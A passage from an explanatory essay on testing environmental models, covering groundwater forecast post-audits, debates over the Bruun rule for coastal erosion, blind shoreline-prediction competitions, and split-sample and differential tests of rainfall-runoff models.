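Their employer, the US Geological Survey, agreed with them and asked its staff to adopt the paper's terms in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04*, sent in February 1993. The agency conceded in the memo that changing the words would not change how much confidence a model deserved. In 2012 the journal *Ground Water* reprinted the two men's 1993 editorial, together with their *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial*, to celebrate ideas that had influenced generations of hydrogeologists.

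### When the concept is wrong

Before writing any equations, a modeller has to decide where an aquifer's water comes from, which layers let it through, and where the system ends. These decisions form the conceptual model. Bredehoeft (2003) warned in *From Models to Performance Assessment* that modellers can often calibrate a model successfully even when its conceptual model is wrong or incomplete.

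Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defined a "surprise" as new data that makes the prevailing conceptual model invalid. From limited data, he estimated that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses. He saw no ready remedy except to collect as many kinds of data as possible and stay willing to revise the conceptual model.

Modellers expected 98 to 99 per cent of the water pumped from the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota to come from an overlying aquifer. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, which uses observations from 1976 to 1998, puts the share at 33 per cent. Another 35 to 53 per cent flowed in sideways through the aquifer, and the rest came from storage or the bedrock. Adjusting the conductivity of a few model blocks would not have corrected the error.

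Bredehoeft's figure of 20 to 30 per cent could be too low or too high. Only new data can produce a surprise, so an analysis that nobody follows up counts as unsurprising even if its concept is wrong, which would make the figure too low. But hydrologists are probably more likely to write about aquifers that surprised them, which would raise it.

Wrong concepts also last because changing one often means rebuilding the whole numerical model, as Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*. They favour developing several rival concepts from the start and rejecting those that new data contradict. This makes surprises less likely, but the true concept may still be one nobody has thought of.

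### Forecasts that did better

Some later audits were more encouraging. Engineers at a military ammunition plant used a groundwater model to design a system of wells that would stop contaminated water from spreading. Andersen and Lu (2003), in *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system*, checked the system about a year after it started. The model had predicted larger changes in water level than occurred, but the wells still contained the contaminated water across the whole required area.

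Kidmose and colleagues (2023), in *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, studied a motorway at Silkeborg in Denmark. The builders had to lower a shallow water table, and modellers had forecast how much water they would need to pump. The forecast was close to the amount the builders pumped.

The excavation also exposed the ground, so Kidmose and colleagues could correct the geology in the model. They then built a second new version, which they calibrated to the pumping data as well. Comparing the versions showed that the original modellers had underestimated the uncertainty in their forecast.

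Calibration without the pumping data left a 95 per cent confidence range of at least 25 powers of ten for the conductivity of the glacial clay, so the old water levels contained almost no information about it. Adding the pumping data narrowed the range to about six powers of ten. The original model's forecast about the pumping was still good, presumably because it did not depend much on the clay's conductivity.

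Both successful forecasts had advantages that the Arizona and Nebraska forecasts lacked. The engineers controlled the pumping themselves, so they didn't have to guess what farmers would do over a decade or more. These two forecasts were also limited to narrow questions and fairly short periods.

### How much can so few audits show?

Few studies have checked groundwater forecasts years later. Kidmose and colleagues undertook their audit partly for that reason, and they cite only about ten earlier ones. Hill, Ye and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Predictive Skill of Groundwater Flow and Transport Simulations*, observe that hydrologists rarely test their methods for predictive skill in practical problems. Voss, in *The future of hydrogeology*, calls much of the work in his field "faith-based" because hydrogeologists believe in their methods but cannot prove that they work.

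The audited models were not a random sample either. An audit requires a surviving forecast, continued measurements and a hydrologist with a reason to compare the two. Heavily pumped basins meet these conditions more often than lightly pumped ones and are also harder to forecast, so "none out of five" does not give the failure rate for groundwater models in general.

Another problem is the age of the Arizona and Nebraska models, which were electric analogs from the 1960s. Modern programs can represent three dimensions, subsidence and the exchange of water with rivers. But better software doesn't supply the missing field data or predict how much people will pump. It also gives modellers more parameters to adjust, which the National Academies saw as the main reason modellers "practically never" declare a model invalidated.

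A classroom exercise from 1988 avoids some of these difficulties, because many properties of the aquifer were known. Graduate students calibrated models by trial and error, then forecast the levels in pumping wells after a change to a river. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* reports that how well a student's model was calibrated had no relation to how well it forecast. The field audits can only suggest that a good fit to past data is a poor guide to which forecast to believe. This exercise tested that directly, though it is only one exercise.

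### Yucca Mountain

No one can audit the forecasts for the proposed nuclear-waste site at Yucca Mountain in time for the result to be useful. Federal rules called for forecasts over 10,000 years, and the government later extended the period to a million years. Anderson had 40 years of data for a 10-year forecast in Arizona. A 10,000-year forecast based on the same data would run 250 times as long as the record.

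Future conditions are also much harder to specify. Anderson misjudged how much water people would pump in the following decade. A modeller of Yucca Mountain has to make assumptions about rainfall, and about where people will live and drill wells, over a period longer than recorded history. Bredehoeft warned that uncertainty about the concept gets worse in long-term predictions, and a surprise that takes 500 years to appear will come too late to inform the decision to license the site.

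The Department of Energy's definition of validation required a model of the site to match the real world, but the available tests could not check how the site would perform over 10,000 years. Oreskes and colleagues also quote a group of scientists who described the first step of validation as developing "a strategy for demonstrating [regulatory] compliance", which assumes that the site will comply.

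Scientists could still check parts of the forecast without waiting 10,000 years. For years, modellers assumed that very little water seeped down through the mountain, until measurements inside it showed that the figure was wrong. The correction was important because seeping water could carry waste away from the repository. Such a check can expose a bad forecast early, but it tests only one input at one time. It doesn't show whether the corrected forecast will hold once the climate changes and the waste containers begin to corrode.

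## Why is the Bruun rule for coastal erosion still in use?

Coastal scientists have had about seventy years to compare the rule Per Bruun proposed in 1954 with real beaches, far longer than regulators can wait to see how a nuclear-waste site performs. These scientists still disagree about whether the rule works. Planners have kept using it, including those in Western Australia who multiply the expected rise in sea level by 100.

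### Deriving the rule

Waves shape a sandy seabed into a slope that is steep near the beach and flatter further out. Coastal Wiki's *Bruun rule for shoreface adaptation to sea-level rise* explains that Bruun assumed the slope's average shape, over many years of storms and calm, stays the same as long as the waves don't change. Under this assumption, if the sea rises slowly, the whole slope moves upward and landward.

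Bruun also assumed a closed sand budget, in which no sand arrives from rivers, deep water or other parts of the coast, and none leaves. Finally, he assumed that the profile ends at the closure depth, beyond which waves move too little sand to matter.

Take a slice of beach one metre long, measured along the shore. It runs from the top of the beach down to the closure depth, over a horizontal distance W (the active width) and a height H (the active height). If the sea rises by S, the seabed has to rise by S across the whole width to keep the water as deep as before, which takes S × W cubic metres of sand. Since no sand comes from outside, waves must take it from the upper beach and the dunes. Each metre that the profile moves landward frees H cubic metres, so a retreat of R metres frees R × H. The two amounts must be equal:

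R × H = S × W, so R = S × W / H

H / W is the average slope, so this is the formula that the engineers at Wanneroo used, written another way.

Suppose the sea rises by half a metre at a beach whose top stands 2 metres above the water. An engineer puts the closure depth at 10 metres, which the seabed reaches 1,000 metres out. The active height is 12 metres, and the retreat is 0.5 × 1,000 / 12, or about 42 metres. A colleague puts the closure depth at 5 metres, which the seabed reaches 400 metres out. The active height is now 7 metres, and the retreat is 0.5 × 400 / 7, or about 29 metres. The deeper closure depth gives the larger retreat because the seabed flattens offshore, so the width grows faster than the height.

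The two engineers agree about the beach and the sea level, but their hazard lines are 13 metres apart, and neither has made an obvious mistake. According to Coastal Wiki, there are several formulas for closure depth, and none suits every coast. The depth also depends on the period considered. According to the article *Closure depth*, it is shallower over the years and decades in which storms alternate with mild weather, and deeper over a century, when sand exchange with the lower part of the slope becomes too large to ignore. The deeper value is more relevant to sea-level rise but harder to observe, because few seabed surveys span a century.

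### The case for abandoning it

In 2004 *Physics Today* ran an article that reported favourably on the Bruun rule. The geologists Cooper and Pilkey objected in a letter, *Questioning the Rules in Coastal Erosion* (2004). They wrote that the rule had no basis in geology or oceanography, and that it survived because it was simple, there was no other approach, and people had "a religious-like belief in the concept". They had found coastal managers using it in at least 26 countries on six continents.

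Some of their objections concern the seabed. Off many beaches, it is a thin cover of sand over rock or mud, which waves cannot reshape as freely as sand. The rule also leaves out the many kinds of currents that carry sand along the bottom. They called the closure depth a "sediment fence" and thought it absurd to assume that no significant amount of sand crosses it. They also complained that, in practice, the rule reduces to the slope of the seabed. That describes the formula fairly, but it is not in itself a reason to reject the rule, since a formula with one parameter could still give good answers.

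Cooper and Pilkey's longer paper, *Sea-level rise and shoreline retreat* (2004), concludes that the rule has no predictive power and that scientists should abandon it. They accept that it advanced the subject in 1954, but argue that later findings have overtaken it and that several field studies disprove it. They also suspect that policy makers' faith in it may have held back research into how coasts really respond. Pilkey later made a similar case against quantitative models of nature in general.

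### What its defenders say

Defenders of the rule first cite laboratory experiments in which researchers built beaches in wave tanks, raised the water level and measured the new profile. Coastal Wiki reports that the results agree reasonably well with the rule, provided the waves run long enough for the beach to reach equilibrium. A tank is a good place to test the mechanism because the walls keep the sand in and the experimenter controls the waves. For the same reason, success in a tank is weak evidence that the rule works on a coast where sand enters and leaves.

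The defenders' next answer is to add the missing sand. In the extended version of the rule, V is the net amount of sand that each metre of shore loses over the period, and a gain counts as negative:

R = (S × W + V) / H

In the example with the deeper closure depth, raising the seabed takes 500 cubic metres of sand for each metre of shore. If the half-metre rise takes 50 years and currents bring in 10 cubic metres a year, they supply all of that sand, and the shoreline stays where it is. If currents remove 10 cubic metres a year instead, the retreat doubles to about 83 metres. A modest error in the sand budget can change the predicted retreat by as much as the whole rise in sea level does. Coastal Wiki adds that a large, lasting gain or loss would change the shape of the profile, and even the extended formula would then be only approximate.

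Defenders also say that people misuse the rule. In *The Bruun rule of erosion by sea-level rise* (1988), Bruun himself discussed the boundary conditions and adjustments that make it useful, and listed full equilibrium of the profile as an assumption. Coastal Wiki attributes much of the poor agreement with observations to users who ignore such conditions. For instance, the rule does not apply in its original form where a seawall stops the beach from moving back, so that the beach gets narrower or lower instead.

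### Can anyone test it on a real beach?

According to Coastal Wiki, nobody has convincingly validated or falsified the original rule with field evidence. Cooper and Pilkey, however, say that field studies have disproved it.

The Bruun rule is hard to test partly because the effect it predicts is small. If the sea rises 4 millimetres a year and the slope is 1 in 100, the rule predicts 40 centimetres of retreat a year. Storms and shifting currents can move a shoreline by ten metres or more within a couple of years, so the trend may take decades to emerge. By then something else has often changed too, such as the supply of sand from a river or the number of seawalls.

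The rule is also logically hard to test. When it fails on a beach, its defenders can reply that the sand budget was not closed, and they will usually be right. Coastal Wiki describes coasts without significant long-term gains or losses of sand along the shore as the exception. Because the closed budget is an auxiliary assumption, a failure need not count against the rule itself. A success is also ambiguous, because a gain of sand may have offset an error in the closure depth.

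If a beach profile keeps its shape and no sand enters or leaves, the retreat predicted by the Bruun rule follows from geometry. Real beaches may not behave this way, but scientists can check parts of that assumption without waiting for the shoreline to move. They can survey a profile repeatedly to see whether its shape lasts, or look for the sand that should have settled offshore. *A Re-Evaluation of Bruun's Rule and Supporting Evidence* found no hard evidence that rising seas had moved sand from the slope off the beach to the gentler "ramp" where the rule requires it to settle, although it accepted that the rule applies to the beach and the water close to shore.

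The extended version is testable only if somebody measures the gains and losses separately. If a modeller instead sets V to whatever value makes the formula match the observed retreat, the formula will fit every beach perfectly, which would be the unconstrained calibration that Oreskes criticised.

Researchers can also test the more practical claim that the rule gives useful numbers on the coasts where people use it. Its defenders can't dismiss a failure there by saying that the rule's conditions were not met, because planners relied on its numbers there anyway.

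### Hindcasts at three beaches

Seenath and Dale (2024), in *On the Bruun Rule suitability for modelling shoreline change*, tested this practical claim with hindcasts, which are predictions of changes that have already happened. They applied the rule every 5 metres along beaches in New York, Puerto Rico and southern California and compared the results with surveys. They also compared the rule with MIKE21, a commercial program that simulates waves, currents and moving sand.

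Their measure was the Brier skill score:

score = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors of assuming no change)

A perfect prediction scores 1. A prediction only as accurate as assuming the shoreline stayed still scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

The short hindcasts covered 18 months in Puerto Rico, about two years in New York and just over two and a half years in California. In New York the sea rose only 8 millimetres, for which the rule predicts less than a metre of retreat, but parts of the shoreline retreated by up to 13 metres and others advanced by nearly 5. The rule scored 0 in Puerto Rico and California and 0.2 in New York. Seenath and Dale acknowledge that nobody should expect a few millimetres of sea-level rise to have a detectable effect on a beach's position, so these results are weak evidence against the rule.

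The long hindcast, for New York from 1966 to 2016, is stronger evidence against the rule. The sea rose 0.2 metres. With an active height of 5.34 metres and widths between 293 and 491 metres, the rule predicts a retreat of about 11 to 18 metres, but two-thirds of the shoreline advanced. The rule scored −13, meaning its squared errors added up to 14 times those from assuming the shoreline would not move.

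But this beach has 43 groynes, which are walls built out into the sea to trap sand drifting along the shore, and engineers had also added sand to part of the island. Its sand budget was plainly not closed. Seenath and Dale deliberately chose such sites because people keep applying the rule to them. Their result is good evidence against doing that, but poor evidence about an untouched beach with a closed sand budget.

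They blame the failure on the rule's assumption that retreat is proportional to sea-level rise and on its neglect of currents near the shore. The neglect of the sand those currents move seems the better explanation. The extended formula is just as linear in sea level, yet it can predict an advancing shoreline once it includes the sand that the groynes trapped. A different closure depth would not have corrected the original rule's prediction in New York, because the rule can only predict retreat when the sea rises.

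MIKE21 scored 0.2 over the same fifty years, and between 0.2 and 0.5 in the short hindcasts. It did better than the rule over the long period, but the rule's score of −13 exaggerates the advantage, because 0.2 is only a modest improvement on assuming no change. Seenath had also calibrated MIKE21 for these beaches, but the rule had no such adjustment. For 2014 to 2064, with a further 0.28 metres of sea-level rise, the rule predicts an average retreat of about 4.5 metres in Puerto Rico, while MIKE21 predicts an average advance of 4.6 metres.

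### Two forecasts for the Spanish coast

Researchers can also judge the rule by comparing it with a more elaborate model of the same future. *Climate change-driven shoreline change along the Catalan coast (NW Mediterranean)* (Romero-Martín, Reyns and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at two sites near Barcelona. The Llobregat delta has fine sand and a gentle slope, while the Maresme coast has coarse sand and a steeper slope.

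Their alternative to the Bruun rule, the Probabilistic Coastline Recession model, generates a random century of storms from local wave records. It then simulates how the beach erodes in each storm and recovers between storms while the sea slowly rises. The researchers repeated this up to 100,000 times to get a range of outcomes, then subtracted the retreat that storms alone would cause to isolate the retreat due to sea-level rise.

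| Retreat due to sea-level rise after 2023, high emissions | Llobregat | Maresme |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of the active profile | 0.0134 | 0.0294 |
| Bruun rule, by 2050 | 15 m | 7 m |
| Storm model (median), by 2050 | 4 m | 2.5 m |
| Bruun rule, by 2100 | 56 m | 26 m |
| Storm model (median), by 2100 | 33 m | 27 m |

The Bruun rule and the storm model predict nearly the same retreat at Maresme by 2100, but at Llobregat the rule predicts about 70 per cent more. Romero-Martín and colleagues call the higher figure an overestimate, but that is true only if the storm model is right, which nobody can check yet. They calibrated the model's recovery rate so that the beach would hold its position without sea-level rise, then kept the rate fixed for the rest of the century. They acknowledge that rising seas may slow the recovery, in which case the storm model's figures could be too low.

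The figures for 2050 differ at both sites, but a single survey that year could hardly distinguish a 15-metre contribution from a 4-metre one, because storms cause so much variation. With storms included, the storm model gives Llobregat a one-in-ten chance of retreating more than 83 metres by 2050.

### A forecast for every sandy beach

In March 2020, Michalis Vousdoukas and colleagues published a widely reported forecast that almost half of the world's sandy beaches could be close to extinction by 2100. For each stretch of coast, they extended the shoreline's past trend and added the retreat calculated with the Bruun rule. They multiplied the Bruun rule's result by a correction factor, drawn at random between 0.1 and 1, to allow for local conditions. They counted a beach as seriously threatened if they forecast that its shoreline would retreat more than 100 metres.

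Cooper, Pilkey and nine other coastal scientists replied that beaches can retreat without disappearing. Given room, a beach moves inland as the sea rises, and many beaches have been doing so for thousands of years. They wrote that on most coasts rising water pushes sand towards the land, whereas the Bruun rule predicts that it settles offshore. They found no evidence for the spread of values used for the correction factor. They also described the study as a local analysis repeated across the planet, so errors at each beach would carry through to the total.

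Vousdoukas, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Sandy beaches can survive sea-level rise*, answered that they had forecast the position of the shoreline, not the width of the beach. They argued that buildings and roads now leave many beaches no room to move inland. They said reviews of field and laboratory studies had confirmed the rule's basic idea, that a beach shifts upward and landward as the sea rises if no other sand enters or leaves. They conceded that scientists had questioned the rule's numerical accuracy for decades, especially for local decisions. But they knew of no better method for the whole globe, and asked readers to treat their results as a first estimate.

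Part of the dispute was over the word "extinction", and the critics were right about that, because a retreat of 100 metres does not destroy a beach that has dunes or open land behind it. The harder question is whether the rule can be accurate on average over thousands of beaches when it is unreliable on single ones. It can if its local errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions then largely cancel. But if the rule predicts the wrong direction of sand movement on most coasts, its errors share a cause and will not cancel.

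The correction factor does not settle this. Vousdoukas and colleagues based it on studies that compared the Bruun rule with more physical models, including the kind of storm model later used at Llobregat. Adjusting one unchecked method to agree better with other unchecked methods may well have improved the forecast, but it did not base the forecast on observed retreat.

### Predicting a hidden shoreline

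Coastal modellers have found a stricter way to test shorter forecasts. In a blind test, the organisers withhold the observations modellers must predict, so nobody can adjust a model to fit them. *Blind testing of shoreline evolution models* (Montaño, Coco and colleagues, 2020) describes one such test, a competition called ShoreShop. Modellers received 15 years of shoreline positions from cameras at Tairua beach in New Zealand and had to predict the next three years.

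The 19 models generally did worse on the hidden years than on the years used to calibrate them. The drop was clearest for some of the machine-learning models, which had fitted the earlier years very well. Montaño and colleagues also compared the models with a straight trend line. The line followed none of the shoreline's ups and downs, yet it beat some of the models on several measures. The average of all the models did better than most of the individual models.

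A second competition, ShoreShop 2.0, hid the location as well. In *Benchmarking shoreline prediction models over multi-decadal timescales*, Mao, Coco and colleagues (2025) gave modellers data for "BeachX" and told them only that it was a sandy beach in a bay. The organisers kept the beach's shape and orientation but removed anything that would reveal its location. BeachX was Curl Curl Beach in Sydney, which is about a kilometre long.

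Participants received wave and sea-level data, a few facts about the sand and the seabed, and shoreline positions from satellite images for 1999 to 2018, roughly one every two weeks. From these they had to predict the shoreline for 2019 to 2023 and for 1951 to 1998. The organisers scored the predictions on three lines across the beach, near its northern end, in the middle and near its southern end.

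Participants made 34 blind submissions. Twelve were statistical or machine-learning models, and 22 were hybrids that combined simple physical rules with parameters fitted to the data. All 34 covered the five-year period, and 29 also covered the earlier one. The best predictions missed by about 10 metres over both periods. The satellite measurements of shoreline position have a typical error of 8.9 metres, so the best models' errors were about as large as the measurement error. The two types of model did equally well overall, although some participants had expected machine learning to do better.

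This is a much better test than a fit to past data, and the result is impressive, though with some caveats. For the years before 1986, the organisers had only six shoreline positions, all from aerial photographs, so the "50-year" result depends mostly on the period from 1986 to 1998. In the middle of the beach, the real shoreline varied by little more than the satellite error, and a forecast that it would stay at its average would have missed by a similar amount. Many models underestimated the most extreme positions, which matter most to people who own houses behind the beach. Some of the best models over five years were among the worst over the longer period.

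The modellers also received estimates of the actual wave conditions for the hidden years, much as an auditor reruns an old groundwater model with the pumping that really took place. ShoreShop therefore tested whether a model can predict the shoreline from known waves, but a real forecast would also have to predict the waves.

After the organisers released the hidden positions, modellers submitted 12 more models. Mao and colleagues report that all but one of these improved in accuracy. They kept these results separate from the blind ones because the modellers could now see the answers. Some of the improvement was probably genuine, because participants had learned at the workshop that smoothing the noisy satellite data helped.

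Both competitions used natural beaches in bays, without engineering works or large gains or losses of sand. Mao and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other coasts. The New York beach, with its 43 groynes, would have been a much harder test.

Twenty of the models also made projections to 2100, and 15 of those included sea-level rise. In seven of the 15, the worst seasonal erosion near the southern end of the beach reached the foot of today's dunes by the last years of the century. The organisers did not score these projections because there are no observations yet to compare them with. The hybrid models relied heavily on the Bruun rule to estimate the retreat caused by sea-level rise.

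Success over five or fifty years is weak evidence that the models get the effect of sea-level rise right. Curl Curl has an average slope of 0.022, so the Bruun rule gives about 4.5 metres of retreat for every 10 centimetres of sea-level rise, which is half the error in a shoreline position measured by satellite. Waves caused most of the movement in the tested years, so a model could have scored well even with the effect of sea level quite wrong. Over a century the retreat from sea-level rise adds up, and this untested part of the model matters far more.

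### Why planners still use it

In 2004, Cooper and Pilkey gave seven reasons for the rule's survival, several of which concern convenience. The rule is a short formula that anyone can apply, and many people already use it. They also blamed scientists who promoted it or used it uncritically, and the difficulty of weighing the supposed proofs against the supposed disproofs. It was honest of them to include this last reason, but it is in tension with their claim that field studies have disproved the rule.

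The most important reason is probably the lack of a substitute. Cooper and Pilkey conceded that nobody had developed a model of shoreline retreat that works everywhere, and no agreed replacement has appeared since. MIKE21 needs detailed surveys of the seabed and records of waves, wind and tides. The storm model needs wave records and repeated measurements of the shoreline. Seenath and Dale point out that small islands, which are among the places most at risk, often lack such data. Planners there can still use the Bruun rule, because they can get a slope from a chart and multiply.

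Newer shoreline models also use the rule to calculate the part of their projections that depends on sea level, so a manager who buys one to avoid the rule may still be relying on it. Mao and colleagues expect that long satellite records will soon make it possible to test alternatives on many coasts.

Current Australian guidance keeps the rule but narrows its use. CoastAdapt recommends it for a first look at which sandy coasts might be sensitive to sea-level rise, followed by a proper study of any that seem at risk. It advises against using the rule on its own to predict shoreline positions, draw hazard lines or support statutory decisions. Western Australia's policy, which predates this advice, does use its multiplier of 100 to draw hazard lines, though alongside other allowances.

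Screening demands less accuracy than drawing a line on a map, but the rule still has to identify the right beaches. At the two Spanish sites, both methods project that Llobregat will lose more ground than Maresme by 2100. The Bruun rule projects about twice as much loss at Llobregat as at Maresme, which would make Llobregat a much higher priority for further study. The storm model projects only about a fifth more.

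## How do hydrologists test a model outside the conditions it was fitted to?

Hydrologists can calibrate a model on part of a river's flow record, then test how well it predicts the rest. Gauges on many rivers have recorded the flow every day for decades, through floods and droughts. Coastal modellers don't yet have a comparable record of how beaches respond to a metre of sea-level rise.

Most of this work concerns rainfall-runoff models, which use the rain that falls on a catchment (the land that drains to one point on a river) to calculate how much water flows past that point each day. The simpler ones treat the catchment as a few connected tanks that fill with rain, then drain or lose water to evaporation. GR4J, a widely used French model, has only four parameters to calibrate.

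Hydrologists usually use a split-sample test. With a record from 1981 to 2010, a modeller might calibrate the model on the first 15 years and then run it on the last 15 without changing the parameters.

Oreskes and colleagues noted that modellers usually readjust the parameters after a poor score on the unused data, which makes the test "merely a part of the calibration". They are right about any modeller who does this, because no unused data are left to test the new parameters. But a modeller who reports the poor score and leaves the parameters alone learns how much accuracy the model loses in new years. Blind tests such as ShoreShop prevent readjustment by keeping the answers secret.

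### What counts as a good score

Hydrologists usually score a model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared differences between the observed flows and their average)

It has the same form as the score Seenath and Dale used for the Bruun rule, but here a model scores 0 if it is no more accurate than predicting the average flow every day.

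The efficiency score can make a poor model look good. Suppose a river's seasonal flows are 8, 52, 94 and 46 in one year and 12, 48, 86 and 54 in the next. Their average is 50, and their squared differences from it add up to 6,480. Someone with no model of the river could predict the average for each season, which is 10, 50, 90 and 50. The squared errors would add up to 80, giving an efficiency of 1 − 80 / 6,480, or 0.99.

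A model of the same river with an efficiency of 0.95 sounds excellent. Yet its squared errors add up to 324, about four times those of the seasonal averages. If the seasonal averages replace the overall average in the formula, the model's score falls to 1 − 324 / 80, or about −3. (The example is slightly unfair to the model, because the seasonal averages come from the same two years that they predict. With a longer record, a modeller would calculate them from other years.)

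The river's flow varies so much between seasons that almost any prediction with high flow in the right season is more accurate than the overall average. On a steadier river, where the squared differences from the average add up to only 100, the same squared errors, which total 80, would give a score of 0.2. So it can be misleading to compare efficiencies between rivers, or between wet and dry periods on one river.

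Seibert (2001), in *On the need for benchmarks in hydrological modelling*, complained that modellers often report "acceptable accuracy" without an agreed standard for what is acceptable. A simple baseline such as the seasonal average gives the phrase some meaning, since a model that can't beat it adds nothing to what people could already predict from the time of year.

### Klemeš's four tests

A split-sample test supports only the claim that the model works on the same river in other years with a similar climate. People often want to use a model beyond those conditions, for example to estimate the flow of a river that has no gauge or to plan a water supply for a drier century.

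Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that the test should match the difficulty of the task. For a river without a gauge, he recommended a proxy-basin test, in which the modeller calibrates the model on one gauged river, predicts the flow of another in the same region, then swaps the two. If the model fails, there is little reason to trust it on the ungauged river, where its predictions can't be checked.

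For a changed climate, Klemeš recommended a differential split-sample test, which splits the record into two parts that differ roughly as the future is expected to differ from the present. A modeller preparing for a drier climate calibrates on wet years and predicts dry ones. In the hardest test, the modeller calibrates on the wet years of one river and predicts the dry years of another.

*Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models* (Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of running all four tests with the GR4J model on 600 French catchments. The scores are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, calculated on the square roots of the flows so that floods don't dominate them.

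| Test | Claim it supports | Median score in France |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | The model works on this river in a similar climate | 0.80 |
| Differential split-sample | It works on this river in a different climate | 0.79 |
| Proxy-basin | It works on a similar river without a gauge | 0.55 |
| Proxy-basin and differential combined | It works on a river without a gauge in a different climate | 0.54 |

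Andréassian and colleagues call the drop in performance drastic, but nearly all of it comes from moving the model to a different river. Changing the climate lowered performance by only 0.01. The wet and dry periods in the French records may differ less than the present and future climates do, so this result may not hold under future climate change. A differential test cannot test a model on a larger contrast than the record contains.

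Klemeš wrote that his scheme contained no original ideas, and that even passing all its tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. By 2009, only the split-sample test was in standard use. Andréassian and colleagues compare the harder tests to car crash tests, and point out that Volvo doesn't limit its tests to snowy Swedish roads. They suspect that modellers avoid the harder tests because the results are so disappointing.

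A more detailed model does not necessarily do better. Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996), in *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, adapted Klemeš's scheme to compare three models on three catchments in Zimbabwe. One model represented a catchment as a simple set of tanks and another was a detailed physical simulation, but all three performed about equally well when calibrated on a year of data.

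### From wet years to dry ones

The differential test is tougher in south-eastern Australia than in France because the Australian climate varies so much. Average rainfall there can differ by about 10 per cent from one decade to the next, and river flow by far more.

In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions* (2012), Coron, Andréassian and colleagues tested three models on records from 216 Australian catchments. They calibrated each model on every ten-year period in a catchment's record, then ran it on every other ten-year period that didn't overlap. For most catchments, this produced 156 tests of each model. To avoid the problems of comparing Nash–Sutcliffe scores between periods, they measured how much larger a model's error was than when they calibrated it on the test years.

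When the calibration and test decades had similar rainfall, the error was typically 18 to 20 per cent larger. When the calibration decade was 15 per cent wetter than the test decade, the error was about 30 per cent larger for two of the models and 40 per cent for the third. The models consistently predicted too much water in decades drier than the one they were calibrated on, and too little in wetter decades.

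Part of the reason may be that the river gets only the rain that is left after other losses. In these catchments that is about 15 per cent on average, so out of 1,000 millimetres of rain, 150 reach the river and most of the other 850 evaporate. A model that underestimates the losses by 5 per cent adds 42 millimetres to its estimate of river flow, making the estimate 28 per cent too high.

Vaze and colleagues had earlier tested calibrated models on 61 Australian catchments and concluded that the models generally gave acceptable results if rainfall was no more than 15 per cent lower, or 20 per cent higher, than in the calibration period. This rule is convenient, but it assumes that the size of the change in rainfall determines whether a model still works.

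The Millennium drought, which lasted from about 1997 to 2008, gave hydrologists a chance to check that assumption. Saft, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Bias in streamflow projections due to climate-induced shifts in catchment response*, calibrated six models on records from outside the drought in 124 catchments, then used them to predict streamflow during it. In some catchments, a given amount of annual rain still produced about as much flow as before, and the models overestimated flow by less than 10 per cent on average. In others, the same rain produced much less flow than before the drought, and the average overestimate was 93 per cent.

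The catchments that changed differed from the rest in slope, tree cover and usual dryness. The severity of the drought did not explain which ones changed. Saft and colleagues mention falling groundwater as one possible cause, but nobody had studied it in enough detail to be sure.

This is a serious problem for the differential split-sample test. Most of the calibration records included dry spells of a few years, but the catchments' behaviour changed only after a longer drought. A modeller who tested a model on one of the shorter spells might therefore have passed it.

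Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed the error either. Where catchments had changed, the six models' average overestimates ranged from 36 to 140 per cent. If the true flow was 100, they predicted between 136 and 240, with an average of 193. Someone who saw only the predictions would assume the true flow was within roughly 25 to 30 per cent of 193, a range that doesn't include 100. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought*, a later study of five models in 155 Australian catchments, likewise found that the models overestimated flow during a 13-year dry period.

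### Was it the model or the calibration?

A model can fail a test because its parameters were poorly chosen, even if its equations are sound. Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, suspected that this was often the case. Suppose one set of parameters scores 0.9 in wet years and 0.2 in dry ones, while another scores 0.8 and 0.75. An ordinary calibration on the wet years would discard the second set because it scores slightly worse in those years.

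Fowler and colleagues ran five models in 86 Australian catchments, a total of 430 combinations, and searched for parameters that performed acceptably in both wet and dry periods. By the more lenient of their two standards, 282 combinations failed the differential test, but the search found acceptable parameters for 155 of them. By the stricter standard, 347 failed, and the search found acceptable parameters for 120.

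So the equations could often perform better than they did in the test. But Fowler and colleagues found the better parameters by using the dry years as well as the wet ones. For a forecaster in a wet decade, who doesn't yet have data from the dry years, the failed test was a fair warning. The Fowler result matters more to someone deciding whether to build a new model or calibrate the old one differently.

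Recalibrating a large physical model dozens of times can be impractical, and some models have no parameters to recalibrate, so other hydrologists have looked for tests that don't require it. In *Technical note*, Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021) propose a test that needs only one simulation, covering at least 20 years. They calculate the model's error for each year and check whether it rises or falls with temperature, rainfall or humidity. A model that predicts too much water in every warm year will probably do so in a warmer climate. They tried this with GR4J on 21 French catchments and found such a pattern in all but six. The test is milder than Coron's because it compares single years with the average of the whole record, and passing it is again necessary but not sufficient.

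Machine learning has not removed the problem. *Assessing rainfall runoff models for climate change* compared two conventional models with two machine-learning ones. Both types could reproduce the river's response to rain, but the conventional models did better in the differential test.

### Equifinality

The hydrologist Keith Beven has argued for decades that searching for the best set of parameters is a mistake, because many sets usually fit the record about equally well. He and other hydrologists call this nonuniqueness equifinality. Beven (2014) traces the idea to computer experiments with random parameters that he began at the University of Virginia in 1980.

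Take a river fed by rain and melting snow:

flow = a × rain + b × snowmelt

Suppose that rain and snowmelt were equal in every year of the record. In a year with 100 units of each, a model with weights a = 0.9 for rain and b = 0.1 for snowmelt gives a flow of 100, and so does one with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the record equally well. But in a later year with 120 units of rain and 100 of snowmelt, the model that relies mostly on rain predicts 118, and the one that relies mostly on snowmelt predicts 102.

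A split-sample test could not have distinguished these models, because rain and snowmelt were equal in both halves of the record. A differential test would have distinguished them only if the record contained some years in which rain and snowmelt differed.

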